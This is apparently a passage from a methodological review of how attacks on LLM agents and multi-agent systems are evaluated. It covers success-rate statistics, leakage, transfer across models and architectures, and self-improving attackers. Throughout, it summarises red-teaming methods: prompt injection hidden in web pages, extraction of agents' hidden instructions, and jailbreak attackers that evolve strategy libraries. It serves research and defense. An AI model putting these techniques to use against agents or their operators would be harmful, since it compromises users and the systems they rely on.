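An attack that never succeeded in 20 tasks may have a true success rate of up to about 14%, at the one-sided 95% limit. Xu and colleagues used 20 tasks for each workflow, and many of their baseline results are 0.0%. If an attack had no successes in 200 independent cases pooled across workflows, the limit would fall to 1.5%, but 20 tasks are too few to call a single workflow immune. If the judge detects only 65% of successes, the limit for zero observed successes in 20 tasks rises to 21%.

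### Comparing two attacks on the same tasks

Researchers can get more out of a small test by running both attacks on the same tasks and keeping the results for each task. Suppose they do this with 100 forbidden refunds:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 25 | 15 |
| A fails | 5 | 55 |

A's success rate is 40% and B's is 30%. On 80 refunds the two attacks had the same result, so those refunds don't favour either. The evidence is in the other 20, of which A won 15. If the attacks were equally good, each of these would be like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5, in either direction, is

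2 × P(15 or more heads in 20 tosses) = 2 × 0.0207 ≈ 0.041.

This is the exact form of McNemar's test, and it gives moderate evidence that A is better. An unpaired test uses only the totals, as if the researchers had tried each attack on a different set of refunds. It gives a probability of about 0.14, which most researchers would treat as inconclusive. The estimated difference is 10 points with or without pairing, but the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 19 points with pairing and from about −3 to 23 without. The unpaired test is weaker because it treats differences in difficulty between refunds as noise, although both attacks faced the same refunds.

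Readers can't run the stronger test when a paper publishes only the two percentages. The paired result is also sensitive to judge error. If three of the 15 cases where only A succeeded were false positives, the split would be 12 to 5 and the probability would rise to 0.14. Having someone reread the 20 disagreements without knowing which attack produced which run would be a quick precaution.

### One hundred cases from two coordinator prompts

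All these calculations assume that the tasks are independent. Jia and colleagues made ReMAS's 100 test cases for each type of agent by pairing each of two coordinator prompts with 50 randomly sampled extraction prompts. If one coordinator prompt is easy to manipulate, all 50 of its cases become easier to attack, so the test provides much less information about coordinators in general than 100 cases with 100 different coordinators would.

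The usual adjustment is the effective sample size:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *n* is the number of cases, *m* is the number in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two cases in the same cluster. The paper doesn't give enough data to calculate ρ. If it were 0.05, which is a fairly weak correlation, the 100 cases would be worth 100/(1 + 49 × 0.05) = 29 independent ones. For the coding agent, where ReMAS succeeded in 89% of cases, the margin of error would grow from about 6 points to 11.

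Adding extraction prompts would help very little, because with two coordinator prompts and ρ = 0.05, the effective sample size can never exceed 2/0.05 = 40. Ten coordinator prompts with ten extraction prompts each would also make 100 cases, but with an effective sample size of about 69. The formula also ignores other overlap between cases, such as the target agents' hidden instructions, which came from only two test prompts per type.

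ReMAS's lead over the older attacks is large enough that it would remain after this adjustment. Smaller differences might disappear, such as the gap between its 89% on the coding agent and its 76% on the writing assistant.

Researchers with more clusters can use a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole clusters at random with replacement and recalculates the result. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) combines this with the correction for judge error in a study of peer review. In each of 10,000 rounds, it draws 82 papers with replacement, draws new values for the judge's error rates from their estimated distributions, and applies the Rogan–Gladen formula. The spread of the results reflects uncertainty from both the sample of papers and the estimated error rates. The method still assumes that the judge's error rates are the same throughout the data, and two coordinator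 prompts would be too few clusters to resample.

### Tasks, repeated runs and retraining

A success rate would change if researchers picked other tasks, repeated the same runs or trained the attacker again. When *R* separately trained attackers each make *r* runs on the same *n* tasks, the variance of the average is roughly

*V*(training)/*R* + *V*(tasks)/*n* + *V*(runs)/(*R* × *n* × *r*).

Repeated runs reduce only the last term. Of the two attacks above, one succeeds 10% of the time on every refund, and the other always works on a tenth of refunds and never on the rest. With one run on each of 20 refunds, both estimated success rates have a standard error of 6.7 points. Ten runs on each refund reduce it to 2.1 points for the first attack but leave it at 6.7 for the second, because rerunning the second attack on the same refund always gives the same result. Only testing more refunds would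 make the second estimate more precise.

Consistent results across runs don't show that the judge is accurate. *LatentBreak* (2025) repeats its tests with three random seeds (numbers that set a program's random choices) and takes the small spread in success rates as a sign that its judge is reliable. But a judge that mistook the same kind of apology for compliance every time would also produce a small spread.

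Retraining matters for attackers such as ReMAS that learn by trial and reward, because a new seed can lead training to a different strategy. Suppose retraining changes an attacker's true success rate with a standard deviation of 8 points, and one trained attacker succeeds on 80% of 100 tasks. The standard error is 4 points for an estimate of that attacker's success rate, but about 9 points for an estimate of the training method's average success rate. Testing the same attacker on 10,000 tasks would only reduce the second figure to about 8. Training four attackers and testing them all on the original 100 tasks would reduce it to less than 6.

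## Generalisation across tasks, models and architectures

Even a precise success rate applies only to the tasks and target systems tested, but papers usually make broader claims. To support a broader claim, researchers test the attack on held-out cases, which played no part in its development, and the choice of these cases determines which claim the result supports.

### What researchers can hold out

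| Held out | In the refund system | Claim that success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Wordings | The same forbidden refunds, requested in new words | The attack doesn't depend on exact phrases |
| Tasks of the same kind | Other customers, products and sums | The attack works on forbidden refunds in general |
| Domains | False invoices, or access to customer data | The attack works on more than refunds |
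| Underlying models | The same four agents running on another model | The attack doesn't exploit a quirk of one model |
| Topologies | A chain instead of a star | The attack doesn't need an orchestrator at the centre |
| Agent software | The same model and roles in another company's framework | The attack doesn't depend on how one program builds instructions and handles tool calls |

An attack's success at one level is weak evidence that it will succeed at the others. The attack in *OTora* (2026) makes agents do needless reasoning. Attack texts tuned on a single task also worked on 50 other tasks for the same agent, but were harder to transfer to other agents. Success can also vary by domain. In *MESA* (2026), average success against teams of agents reached about 35% in customer service but only 7% in debate. The customer-service agents each held different facts, so one corrupted channel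 could mislead their supervisor, whereas the debating agents could all see the question.

Holding out "a new architecture" is vague because multi-agent designs can differ in several ways. Yang and colleagues list eight: topology, message protocol, mix of agents, decision method, shared state, membership, authority and oversight.

Changing only the agent software can matter as much as changing the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran GPT-4o on the same 15 customer-service tasks with four versions of the software, and its score ranged from 40% to 67%. The scores measure performance on legitimate work, not attacks, and 15 tasks is a small sample. Another model's score moved from 73% to 87% when the same configuration was run again.

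Holding out more doesn't always make a test harder. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) presents AutoInject, which trains a small model to write text that makes planted instructions more effective. The paper takes attacks developed on banking tasks against GPT-5-nano and tests them on four other models. One test used only banking tasks and a single malicious goal, while another used eight combinations of task and goal from four domains. The broader test held out more, but AutoInject succeeded more often in it on all four models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, its success rate was 1.7% in the narrow test and 55.8% in the broad one. The eight combinations probably included easier goals. A held-out success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline on the same held-out tasks.

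### How training cases leak into the test

Leakage is any overlap between training and test cases that lets an attacker do well by reusing what it memorised. Most measurements of its effect come from studies of classifiers. Trained attackers also learn from examples, so leakage should affect them too, though the size of the effect may differ.

The most obvious kind of leakage is a test case that also appears in the training data. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) added a fifth of the test set to the training data of a code model. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.08 to 0.11.

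Shared templates have a similar effect even when no two cases are identical. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports that a detector was 100% accurate on a random sample of held-out cases, but 75.5% accurate when most of the test attacks belonged to three types missing from training. In the random sample, 70% of cases had the same first 50 characters as a training case.

A common source can also leave traces in prompts. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a classifier identified which of 18 datasets a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Detectors can use such traces as a shortcut. Their AUC (the probability of ranking a random attack above a random harmless prompt) was between 8 and 16.5 points higher in ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets, than in tests that held out a whole dataset. Similarly, if one language model writes both the training refunds and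 the test refunds, an attacker may learn patterns specific to that model.

ReMAS, the attack that extracts agents' hidden instructions, has some of each kind of overlap. Jia and colleagues used eight sets of hidden instructions per agent type for training and two others for testing, but GPT-4o wrote all of them, and every agent's instructions include the same paragraph telling it to refuse extraction attempts. The extraction prompts that ReMAS rewrites also come from a single pool of 600. The template stage trained on all 600, and the rewriting stage drew 200 at random for each of 56 training agents, so the chance that a given prompt was never drawn is (2/3)⁵⁶, less than one in a billion.

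The test reuses extraction prompts from training, so it can't show whether ReMAS would improve a prompt it had never seen. This reuse is not necessarily unfair, since a real attacker could also train on a collection of prompts and then use the same collection. The shared refusal paragraph is a greater concern, because real companies will word their refusals differently and ReMAS may have learned to get round this particular wording. AutoDAN-Turbo had a similar advantage, as it used the same training data.

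Leakage can also help one method more than another. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr compared AutoInject with RL-Hammer, an earlier attacker that had trained on 114 banking tasks. In the test with eight combinations, RL-Hammer scored lower than AutoInject on four of five models but higher on GPT-5-nano, with 25% to AutoInject's 10%. RL-Hammer's only successes there were on the two banking combinations. AutoInject had also trained on banking, though on only five tasks, and its score of 10% is less than one success in eight on average. If those successes were also in banking, both methods would score zero on the domains that were new to both.

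Researchers can measure the overlap between training and test prompts before they run an attack. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) computes the fraction of test prompts that share any 13 consecutive words with the training data. It also measures how similar in meaning each test prompt is to the closest training prompt, which catches paraphrases. *The Model's Tell* (2026) examines which kind of overlap matters by using separate test sets for new content with familiar attack templates, familiar content with new templates, and cases where both are new.

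### Replaying, rerunning and retraining

When a paper reports that an attack "transfers" to a new target, it may mean any of three tests. Replaying means sending the new target the exact text that worked on the old one, as Xu and colleagues did when they moved MAStrike's attacks from one model to two others. Rerunning means letting the trained attacker write fresh attacks for the new target without further training. Retraining means applying the training procedure to the new target. In an invented example, two methods for attacking the refund system change places depending on which test the researchers choose:

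| Test on a new model | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the old emails | 12% | 20% |
| Rerun the trained attacker | 45% | 30% |
| Retrain on the new model | 50% | 60% |

B's emails are more general, so they transfer better to the new model. A's trained attacker is better at adjusting to replies, but B gains more from training on the new model. Someone who finds a leaked collection of old emails can only replay them. Someone who has bought a trained attacker can rerun it against the new system, and a well-funded adversary with a private copy of that system can retrain the attacker. Retraining also adds many more runs to the attack budget.

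Replaying fixed attacks can badly underestimate the risk. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected malicious instructions from real websites and tried them on agents that browse the web. Unchanged, the instructions succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the model. When an attacking system could revise them after each failure, the success rates were 31% to 95%. Part of the increase comes from repetition, since the revised attacks had up to 64 attempts and the originals only one. The models' ranking also changed. The unchanged instructions succeeded less often against Kimi K2 (0.6%) than against Claude Sonnet 5 (2.1%), but after revision Kimi K2 was the most vulnerable of the seven models (95%) and Sonnet 5 the least (31%).

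A successful attack may fail when repeated, even on the same model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) replayed 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in a public competition against models that included their original targets. It is fair to compare replay results on a new model with replay results on the original model, because this allows for attacks that first succeeded partly by luck.

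Some papers report a transfer rate that counts only the tasks on which the attack had already worked on another model. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that when an attack succeeded against GPT-5 on a task, it also succeeded against other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 was harder to attack, so its failures were probably on tasks where most agents fail. This kind of transfer rate can be misleading when used to compare attack methods. Suppose method A succeeds on 10 of 100 refunds with the old model and on 8 of those 10 with the new one, while method B succeeds on 60 with the old model and on 30 of those 60 with the new one. A's transfer rate is 80% and B's is 50%, but B causes far more forbidden payments on the new model.

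In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) show the difference between rerunning an attack on a new target and retraining it for that target. They trained a small model to write instructions that hijack agents with tools. The model trained only on tasks from the software site GitHub, against a series of increasingly robust targets that ended with GPT-5.6-Terra. They then tested it on Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, first unchanged and then after further training on that target. The table gives success rates for a single attempt, with the numbers of cases inferred from the published averages.

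| Domain | Role | Cases | Standard fixed attack | Attacker rerun | Attacker retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Training | 180 | 0% | 23.1% | 83.8% |
| Daily life | Held out | 200 | 0% | 14.4% | 57.3% |
| Shopping | Held out | 180 | 0% | 5.1% | 45.1% |
| All three | Mixed | 560 | 0% | 14.2% | 61.9% |
| Held-out domains only | Held out | 380 | 0% | 10.0% | 51.5% |

Yin and colleagues' overall rates of 14.2% and 61.9% include the domain they trained on. Excluding that domain lowers both rates but makes little difference to the conclusion. The exclusion matters more on GPT-6-Luna, where the rerun attacker's rate falls from 21.4% overall to about 9% on the two held-out domains.

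Retraining can also fail completely if the first target is too hard. When Yin and colleagues applied the same training algorithm directly to GPT-5.6-Luna, it scored 0%, because the untrained attacker never succeeded and so received no reward to learn from. When they used GPT-5-nano as an easier first target, it reached 66.3%. If a paper retrains an older method on a strong model and reports 0%, the result may therefore reflect the choice of first target more than the method.

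The attacker retrained on Muse-Spark-1.2 succeeded 45.4% of the time on the next version, Muse-Spark-1.3, compared with 6.7% for the attacker without this extra training. Attacks seem to transfer more easily between closely related models than between models in general. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) likewise concludes that transfer depends on model family as well as model size. In its tests, attacks optimised with access to the internals of open models did not transfer to leading closed models.

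### ReMAS on four other models

Jia and colleagues trained ReMAS on a system running Qwen3-8B and tested it on the same system with four other models. The table shows averages over the seven types of agent, and the share of the original success rate that each attack kept.

| Model running the agents | ReMAS | Share kept | AutoDAN-Turbo | Share kept | ReMAS's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (training) | 81% | | 21% | | 59 points |
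| Mistral 7B | 64% | 79% | 4% | 19% | 60 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 68% | 5% | 24% | 50 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49% | 61% | 18% | 85% | 31 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 60% | 6% | 28% | 42 points |

Whether ReMAS generalises better than AutoDAN-Turbo depends on the measure of loss. On Llama, ReMAS lost 33 percentage points and AutoDAN-Turbo only 15, but ReMAS kept 60% of its success rate and AutoDAN-Turbo 28%. The absolute loss favours weak attacks, since an attack that starts at 21% can't lose more than 21 points. The proportional loss is unstable for weak attacks. For example, a two-point change in AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate on Mistral would change the share it kept by nearly ten points. On Qwen2.5, AutoDAN-Turbo lost less by both measures. Papers should report the success rates so that readers can calculate either loss. The success rate on the new model matters most to an attacker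 choosing between the two methods, and ReMAS had the higher rate on all four.

On every model, at least 99% of ReMAS's queries reached the intended agent, so nearly all of the loss came from failing to extract the instructions afterwards.

Jia and colleagues reran ReMAS on the new models without any feedback, so it couldn't adapt its output to them. The three baselines refine their prompts at test time and could adapt, which makes ReMAS's lead more impressive. The range of targets is narrow, though. All five are open models with seven to nine billion parameters, and Jia and colleagues built ReMAS's attackers from one of them, Qwen2.5 7B. The results give little evidence about much larger models, or about systems whose orchestrator and specialists run on different models.

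### ReMAS on three other architectures

Jia and colleagues also tested designs without a coordinator. In one, every agent answers the query and a language model picks the best answer. In another, a language model scores the agents and passes the query to the most suitable one. In the last, one agent proposes an answer and others review it. These are the averages over the seven agent types, next to the original results:

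| Architecture | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | ReMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator with specialists | 6% | 21% | 81% |
| Best answer chosen | 21% | 32% | 52% |
| Best agent chosen | 33% | 73% | 80% |
| Solver and reviewers | 47% | 79% | 88% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that ReMAS transfers effectively across architectures, but they tested only its rewritten prompts, without the template that gets those prompts past a coordinator. The rewriting stage was trained on individual agents, so it never depended on the coordinator. The tests therefore show that the extraction prompts work when a query reaches the agents more directly, but not whether the part of ReMAS designed for multi-agent systems works on any architecture other than the one it was trained on.

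Both baselines did better on all three new designs than on the original, with PAIR doing three to eight times better. The new architectures were easier targets, so ReMAS's 88% on the design with the solver and reviewers doesn't show that it generalised particularly well. Its lead over AutoDAN-Turbo was 9 points on that design, compared with 59 on the one with the coordinator.

A proper test of the whole method would run both stages of ReMAS, without retraining, on a held-out architecture that still has routing. This architecture could have a second coordinator between the first one and the specialists, ten agents instead of three, or a coordinator that summarises every query before forwarding it.

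### Fifteen agents and five models

Few papers vary both the model and the agent software. *OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 agent products, such as Claude Code and Codex, with each of five models, for 75 combinations. The attack leaves the user's task unchanged and gradually alters the agent's environment, such as its files, tools and memory. The study tested the products one at a time and did not build teams of agents, but its method of analysis would suit teams equally well.

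The average success rate was 85.0%. Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute 73.6% of the variation between combinations to the model and 25.2% to the agent. This two-way decomposition treats each result as a sum:

success rate = overall average + model effect + agent effect + remainder.

For example, the average for Claude Opus 4.8 is 25.9 points below the overall average of 85.0%, and the average for Codex is 3.0 points below it. The predicted rate for Codex running on Opus is therefore 85.0 − 25.9 − 3.0 = 56.1%. The measured rate was 58.4%, a remainder of 2.3 points. The variation due to models is the sum of the squared model effects (each model's difference from the overall average) over all 75 combinations. The same calculation with the agent effects and the remainders gives the variation due to agents and the remaining variation. Dividing each of the three by their total gives the percentages.

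These percentages describe this particular collection of targets. Opus 4.8 was far more robust than the other models, and an agent called Aider had a far lower success rate than the other agents. Aider also completed the fewest legitimate tasks, so it may have been less capable rather than safer. Repeating the decomposition on the published results without one or both of them gives very different answers:

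| Combinations included | Model | Agent | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 74% | 25% | 1% |
| Without Aider | 92% | 6% | 1% |
| Without Opus 4.8 | 13% | 84% | 2% |
| Without either | 41% | 52% | 6% |

It is therefore safer to conclude that the model and the agent can both matter a great deal, and that a single unusual target can dominate the result. Saying that the model matters three times as much as the agent would be a poor summary.

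The small remainder suggests that an agent that is more vulnerable than average with one model will also be more vulnerable than average with the others. Yet the average rank correlation between models was only 0.65, where 1 means that two models rank the agents in the same order. Both results can hold because 11 of the 15 agents have averages between 87% and 91%, so differences of a percentage point or two are enough to change their order, but Aider is last every time.

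The decomposition is a reason to vary both the models and the agents tested. If they were random samples from wider populations, the 75 results would imply a standard deviation of about 15 points between models and 8 between agents. Testing 15 agents on one model would then estimate the average success rate with a standard error of about 15 points. Testing three agents on each of five models also takes 15 combinations, but would reduce the standard error to about 8 points. Tests also need to vary topology along with the model, because the most vulnerable topology was the same across six model families in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) but changed with the model in *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026).

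A comparison between two attacks needs a further step. If Opus is 26 points harder for both attacks, it lowers both rates and leaves the gap alone. The ranking is at risk only when a target suits one attack better than the other. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, make this distinction for rankings of models by ability. Applied to attack methods, their formula becomes roughly

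reliability = *V*(method) / [*V*(method) + *V*(method × task)/*n* + *V*(method × model)/*k* + *V*(rest)/(*n* × *k*)],

where *n* is the number of tasks, *k* is the number of models, and *V*(method × model) is the variance that arises because some attacks suit some models. More tasks shrink the terms that contain *n* but leave the one for models untouched. If *V*(method) and *V*(method × model) are equal, a test on one model can never have a reliability above 0.5, even with a million tasks. With five models the limit is 0.83. In Hardy and colleagues' own data on agent benchmarks, an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

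OpenART can't provide an estimate of *V*(method × model), because all 75 results are for one attack. Chen, Wang and colleagues did compare that attack with a simpler version that changes only the agent's instructions, but only on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The full attack scored 94.7% and the simpler version 81.6%. The gap also varied with the tasks, from about 2 points in the simplest scenarios to 17 in the most complex, so a paper could report almost any advantage in that range depending on which tasks it used.

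### What an average over tasks can hide

Most papers reduce a table of results to one average for each method. Suppose researchers test two attacks on five kinds of forbidden action at the retailer, with the same number of cases for each:

| Domain | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 90% | 20% |
| Invoices | 20% | 30% |
| Discounts | 25% | 35% |
| Address changes | 15% | 20% |
| Customer data | 30% | 40% |
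| Average | 36% | 29% |

A has the higher average but loses in four of the five domains. Without refunds, B's average would be 31% and A's 23%. B's lowest success rate in any domain is also higher, at 20% compared with A's 15%. Each summary is valid for a different purpose. The average estimates how often an attack would succeed if all five goals were equally common. The share of domains won estimates how likely an attack is to do better than the other in a new domain, and the lowest rate shows how far an attacker can rely on it in every domain. The retailer may care most about the highest rate in the table, A's 90% on refunds, because it is a serious problem even if A fails at everything else.

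The average also depends on which attacks and test cases it includes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a mean success rate of 68.3% over eight attacks under one scoring rule. Adding the plain request as a ninth row lowers the mean to 62.1%. If 80% of the retailer's test cases were refunds, A's pooled success rate would be about 77%, even though its success rate in each domain would be unchanged.

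Counting wins can help when averages are close. On the three architectures without a coordinator, ReMAS beat AutoDAN-Turbo in all 21 comparisons, covering seven agent types on each architecture, although several of the leads were only one to three points. The 21 results are not independent because they share attack prompts and a trained attacker, but a single unusual agent type can't explain the lead. ReMAS also won all 28 comparisons on the four other models. The average doesn't show that one of these was nearly a tie, with ReMAS leading by only 33% to 32% on Qwen2.5 for the agent that answers questions.

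### Reporting whole domains that the attacker never saw

A better format would print the result for every method in every domain, twice. One figure would come from an attacker trained on all the domains, and the other from an attacker trained on all except the one in that row. For the same two attacks, the table might look like this:

| Domain | Cases | Plain request | A, domain in training | A, domain held out | B, domain in training | B, domain held out |
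|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 100 | 5% | 90% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Invoices | 100 | 10% | 20% | 15% | 30% | 25% |
| Discounts | 100 | 15% | 25% | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| Address changes | 100 | 5% | 15% | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| Customer data | 100 | 10% | 30% | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| Average | 500 | 9% | 36% | 23% | 29% | 27% |

A's advantage on refunds comes mostly from training on them, and B does slightly better on domains that are new to both. A is still the better choice for stealing refunds if the attacker can practise on them. The plain-request column shows whether a held-out domain was easy to begin with.

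Researchers should repeat the table for each target model and architecture, and state in the caption whether they replayed, reran or retrained the attacks on that target. If they also publish the outcome of each case, readers can calculate any average they prefer and run paired tests. Researchers should define the domains before they see any results, because anyone who can change them afterwards can usually find a division that favours the new method.

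This format requires one training run per domain for each method. ReMAS would need seven training runs, each leaving out one type of agent. Holding out two or three types at once would reduce the number of runs but make the training less varied. Attacks that involve no training, such as PAIR, need only one run, and their two columns would be the same. Even with 500 cases, five domains are a small sample of what an attacker might want, so the held-out average in this example supports a claim about similar retail tasks much better than one about multi-agent systems in general.

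## Measuring attackers that evolve

A success rate describes an attacker at one moment, but many recent attackers change as they work. They keep notes on what succeeded, rewrite their own programs, or train against a defender that is also training. Papers call such attackers "evolving" or "self-improving" and usually support the claim with a success rate that rises over time. The rate would also rise if the attacker merely had more attempts, if researchers kept only the version that happened to score best, or if the defender became weaker.

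### How the attackers improve

Some attackers build up a library of strategies. *Genesis* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) hides text in a web page's code to attack agents that use websites on a person's behalf. For each task, it looks up the ten most relevant strategies in its library. A language model alters those that scored below 5 out of 10, combines those that scored above 5, and writes an attack based on the results. A scorer then gives the attack 10 points if the agent did exactly what the attacker wanted, and between 1 and 9 otherwise. A language model summarises the attempt as a new strategy, in words or in code, and adds it to the library.

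*RedEvoAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) condenses the attacker's experience into one short written guide, called a skill. The attacker has seven jailbreak tools and up to 20 steps per case, and the guide describes which tools to try and when to switch. The system first measures how well each tool works alone. A language model then reads records of past attacks in small batches and proposes edits to the guide. The system keeps an edited guide only if it scores higher than the current one on a separate set of validation cases.

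*T-MAP* searches for many kinds of attack at once. It uses MAP-Elites, a search algorithm from 2015 that keeps the best solution of each kind instead of the best overall. Its archive is a grid of eight kinds of harm and eight styles of attack, and each of the 64 cells holds the most successful prompt so far. In each round, T-MAP picks one cell with a successful prompt and a second cell to improve. A language model works out why the first prompt worked and why the second failed, then writes a new prompt for the second cell, using a running record of which sequences of tool calls tend to work. The new prompt replaces the old one if it does better.

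*AgenticRed* changes the attacking program itself. GPT-5 reads an archive of earlier programs and their success rates, then writes three new ones. Each new program runs on 16 harmful requests, then the best one runs on 50 and joins the archive. After ten generations, the most successful program contained a small evolutionary algorithm. *Learning to Coordinate* can change its team of attacking agents during each attack. A controller reads the target's responses and the remaining budget, then chooses whether to keep the team as it is, edit the agents' instructions, rearrange the agents or stop making changes.

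*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI presented in July 2026. OpenAI trained it by self-play against defenders that were learning at the same time. Each round begins with a task, a defender, a malicious goal and a place for the attack, such as one search result. The attacker can try out drafts on the defender before it submits a final version. An attack that breaks the rules earns nothing. Otherwise, the attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task. Training then updates both models.

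### Few direct tests on multi-agent systems

All of these attackers targeted single agents or models. Genesis attacked web agents, RedEvoAgent attacked coding agents, T-MAP attacked an agent with several tool servers, and GPT-Red attacked agents with tools. AgenticRed and *Learning to Coordinate* attacked chat models. In *Learning to Coordinate*, only the attacker is a multi-agent system, so its results don't measure how secure such systems are.

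*Evo-Attacker* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test, using teams of agents in flat, chain and hierarchical arrangements. The attacker controls the tool results that one agent receives and can alter up to three of them per task. It stores records of successful attacks, retrieves the five most similar ones, and decides whether to alter the current result. Reinforcement learning trains all these decisions together.

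In the flat arrangement, Evo-Attacker lowered the team's score on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, from 67.5 to 38.6. The best of four fixed attacks lowered it to 46.3. Evo-Attacker also beat the best fixed attack on five other benchmarks, by between 4 and 12 points. Its initial memory came from only HumanEval and a shopping benchmark, where its average lead was 9.7 points. Much of that advantage carried over to the other four benchmarks, where the average lead was 6.5 points. The comparison is good evidence that a trained attacker with a memory can beat fixed attacks on a team of agents. But the agents under attack stayed frozen while Evo-Attacker trained, so the comparison doesn't test whether the attacker could keep up with a team that changes.

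Other work on multi-agent systems covers only parts of the problem. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports average success rates below 35% across star, chain and branching topologies before its attacks were optimised, and 100% on at least one topology with every model afterwards. MAStrike and ReMAS also use earlier attempts, but neither was designed to measure improvement against a changing defender. *AdvEvo-MARL* (2025) and *Evo-MARL* (2025) train attackers and multi-agent defenders together, though mainly to produce safer agents. *Evo-MARL* lists stable training with adaptive attackers among the remaining challenges. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) extends this kind of training to tool-using agents and lets the attacker construct whole tasks.

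### Five meanings of "evolutionary capability"

A claim that one attacker evolves better than another could mean several things, and each needs its own measure.

| Meaning | Measure | Example in the refund system |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per unit of budget | Lead over a frozen copy of the attacker after the same number of runs, divided by that number | After 100 runs the attacker reaches 55% and the frozen copy 45%, a gain of 10 points per 100 runs |
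| Gain carried to unseen tasks | Gain on new tasks as a share of the gain on practice tasks | 20 points gained on refunds and 5 on invoices, so 25% carried over |
| Recovery after the defender changes | Share of the lost success that the attacker regains within a fixed budget | Success falls from 60% to 20%, then climbs to 50%, a recovery of 75% |
| Retained skill | The latest attacker's success against an old defender, minus the best earlier result against it | 70% now against 85% before, a loss of 15 points |
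| Variety | Number of distinct attacks in a fixed number of successes | 12 different routes to payment in 30 successes |

These measures can conflict. An attacker that specialises in forged approvals may quickly get better at obtaining refunds but lose variety, so it has nothing left to try when the retailer starts to verify approvals by phone. Researchers should therefore choose their main measure before they run the test, and report the others too.

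### Genesis with and without its library

Genesis had ten attempts at each of 600 test tasks. With GPT-4o, it succeeded on 29.9% of them when Zhang, He and colleagues removed the library and the component that writes strategies. It succeeded on 44.5% when it started with an empty library and filled it during the test, and on 53.0% when it started with a library learned from 240 other tasks. The rise from 29.9% to 44.5% is good evidence of learning, because the number of attempts per task was the same.

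The 44.5% is an average over a sequence during which the library grew from nearly empty to large. A plot of success against position in the sequence would show the learning directly. The library that Genesis learned beforehand also kept growing during the test, so 53.0% isn't the success rate of a finished attacker on unseen tasks. Measuring that rate would require freezing the library before the test.

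Building the learned library also took up to 2,400 attempts, if Genesis made up to ten at each training task. The same number of attempts would have allowed four more at each of the 600 test tasks. If all tasks were equally hard, making 14 attempts instead of ten would raise the success rate from 44.5% to about 56%, which is more than the library achieved. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the true gain from extra attempts would be smaller. Still, over the first 600 tasks, the library may have helped less than the extra attempts would have, although the comparison shifts in the library's favour with every later task that reuses it.

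One ablation suggests that memory helps the attacker more than evolution does. Zhang, He and colleagues removed the scores, which also stopped the attacker from altering and combining strategies, and stored the target's full responses in the library instead. The success rate with GPT-4o fell only from 53.0% to 50.8%.

They also moved libraries between models:

| Library learned with | Tested with GPT-4o | Tested with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Tested with GPT-5 |
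|---|---|---|---|
| No library at the start | 44.5% | 36.1% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 41.7% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.7% | 44.9% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.3% | 38.2% | 24.0% |

On GPT-4o, the libraries from other models worked slightly better than GPT-4o's own. On GPT-5, they added only about two points, which could be chance with 600 tasks, while GPT-5's own library added nearly five. Zhang, He and colleagues conclude that the strategies are highly transferable, but the table supports this much better for GPT-4o than for GPT-5. The same model ran Genesis and the web agent, so the attacker changes along with the target from column to column.

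### A 20-step loop beside a single query

Zhang, Liu and colleagues compare RedEvoAgent, which can take up to 20 steps, with a baseline that sends the plain request once. They also ran the 20-step loop without the guide, which separates the effect of the loop from the effect of what the attacker learned. The table shows results for agents running on Claude Code, with success rates for Agent Security Bench and average harm scores out of 100 for AgentHarm.

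| Benchmark and target model | Plain request, once | Best single tool | Loop without the guide | Loop with the evolved guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench, MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5 | 91.8 | 77.5 | 93.2 |
| Agent Security Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.9 | 94.3 | 96.4 | 99.3 |
| AgentHarm, MiniMax-M2.5 | 9.2 | 18.6 | 15.4 | 20.8 |
| AgentHarm, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47.7 | 67.9 | 34.3 | 74.3 |

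The guide improved the loop in every row. In the first row, the loop alone added 5 points to the plain request, and the guide added another 16. In the last row, the loop without the guide did worse than a single plain request. A human-written guide was little better than none in most settings, so the improvement didn't come merely from having instructions.

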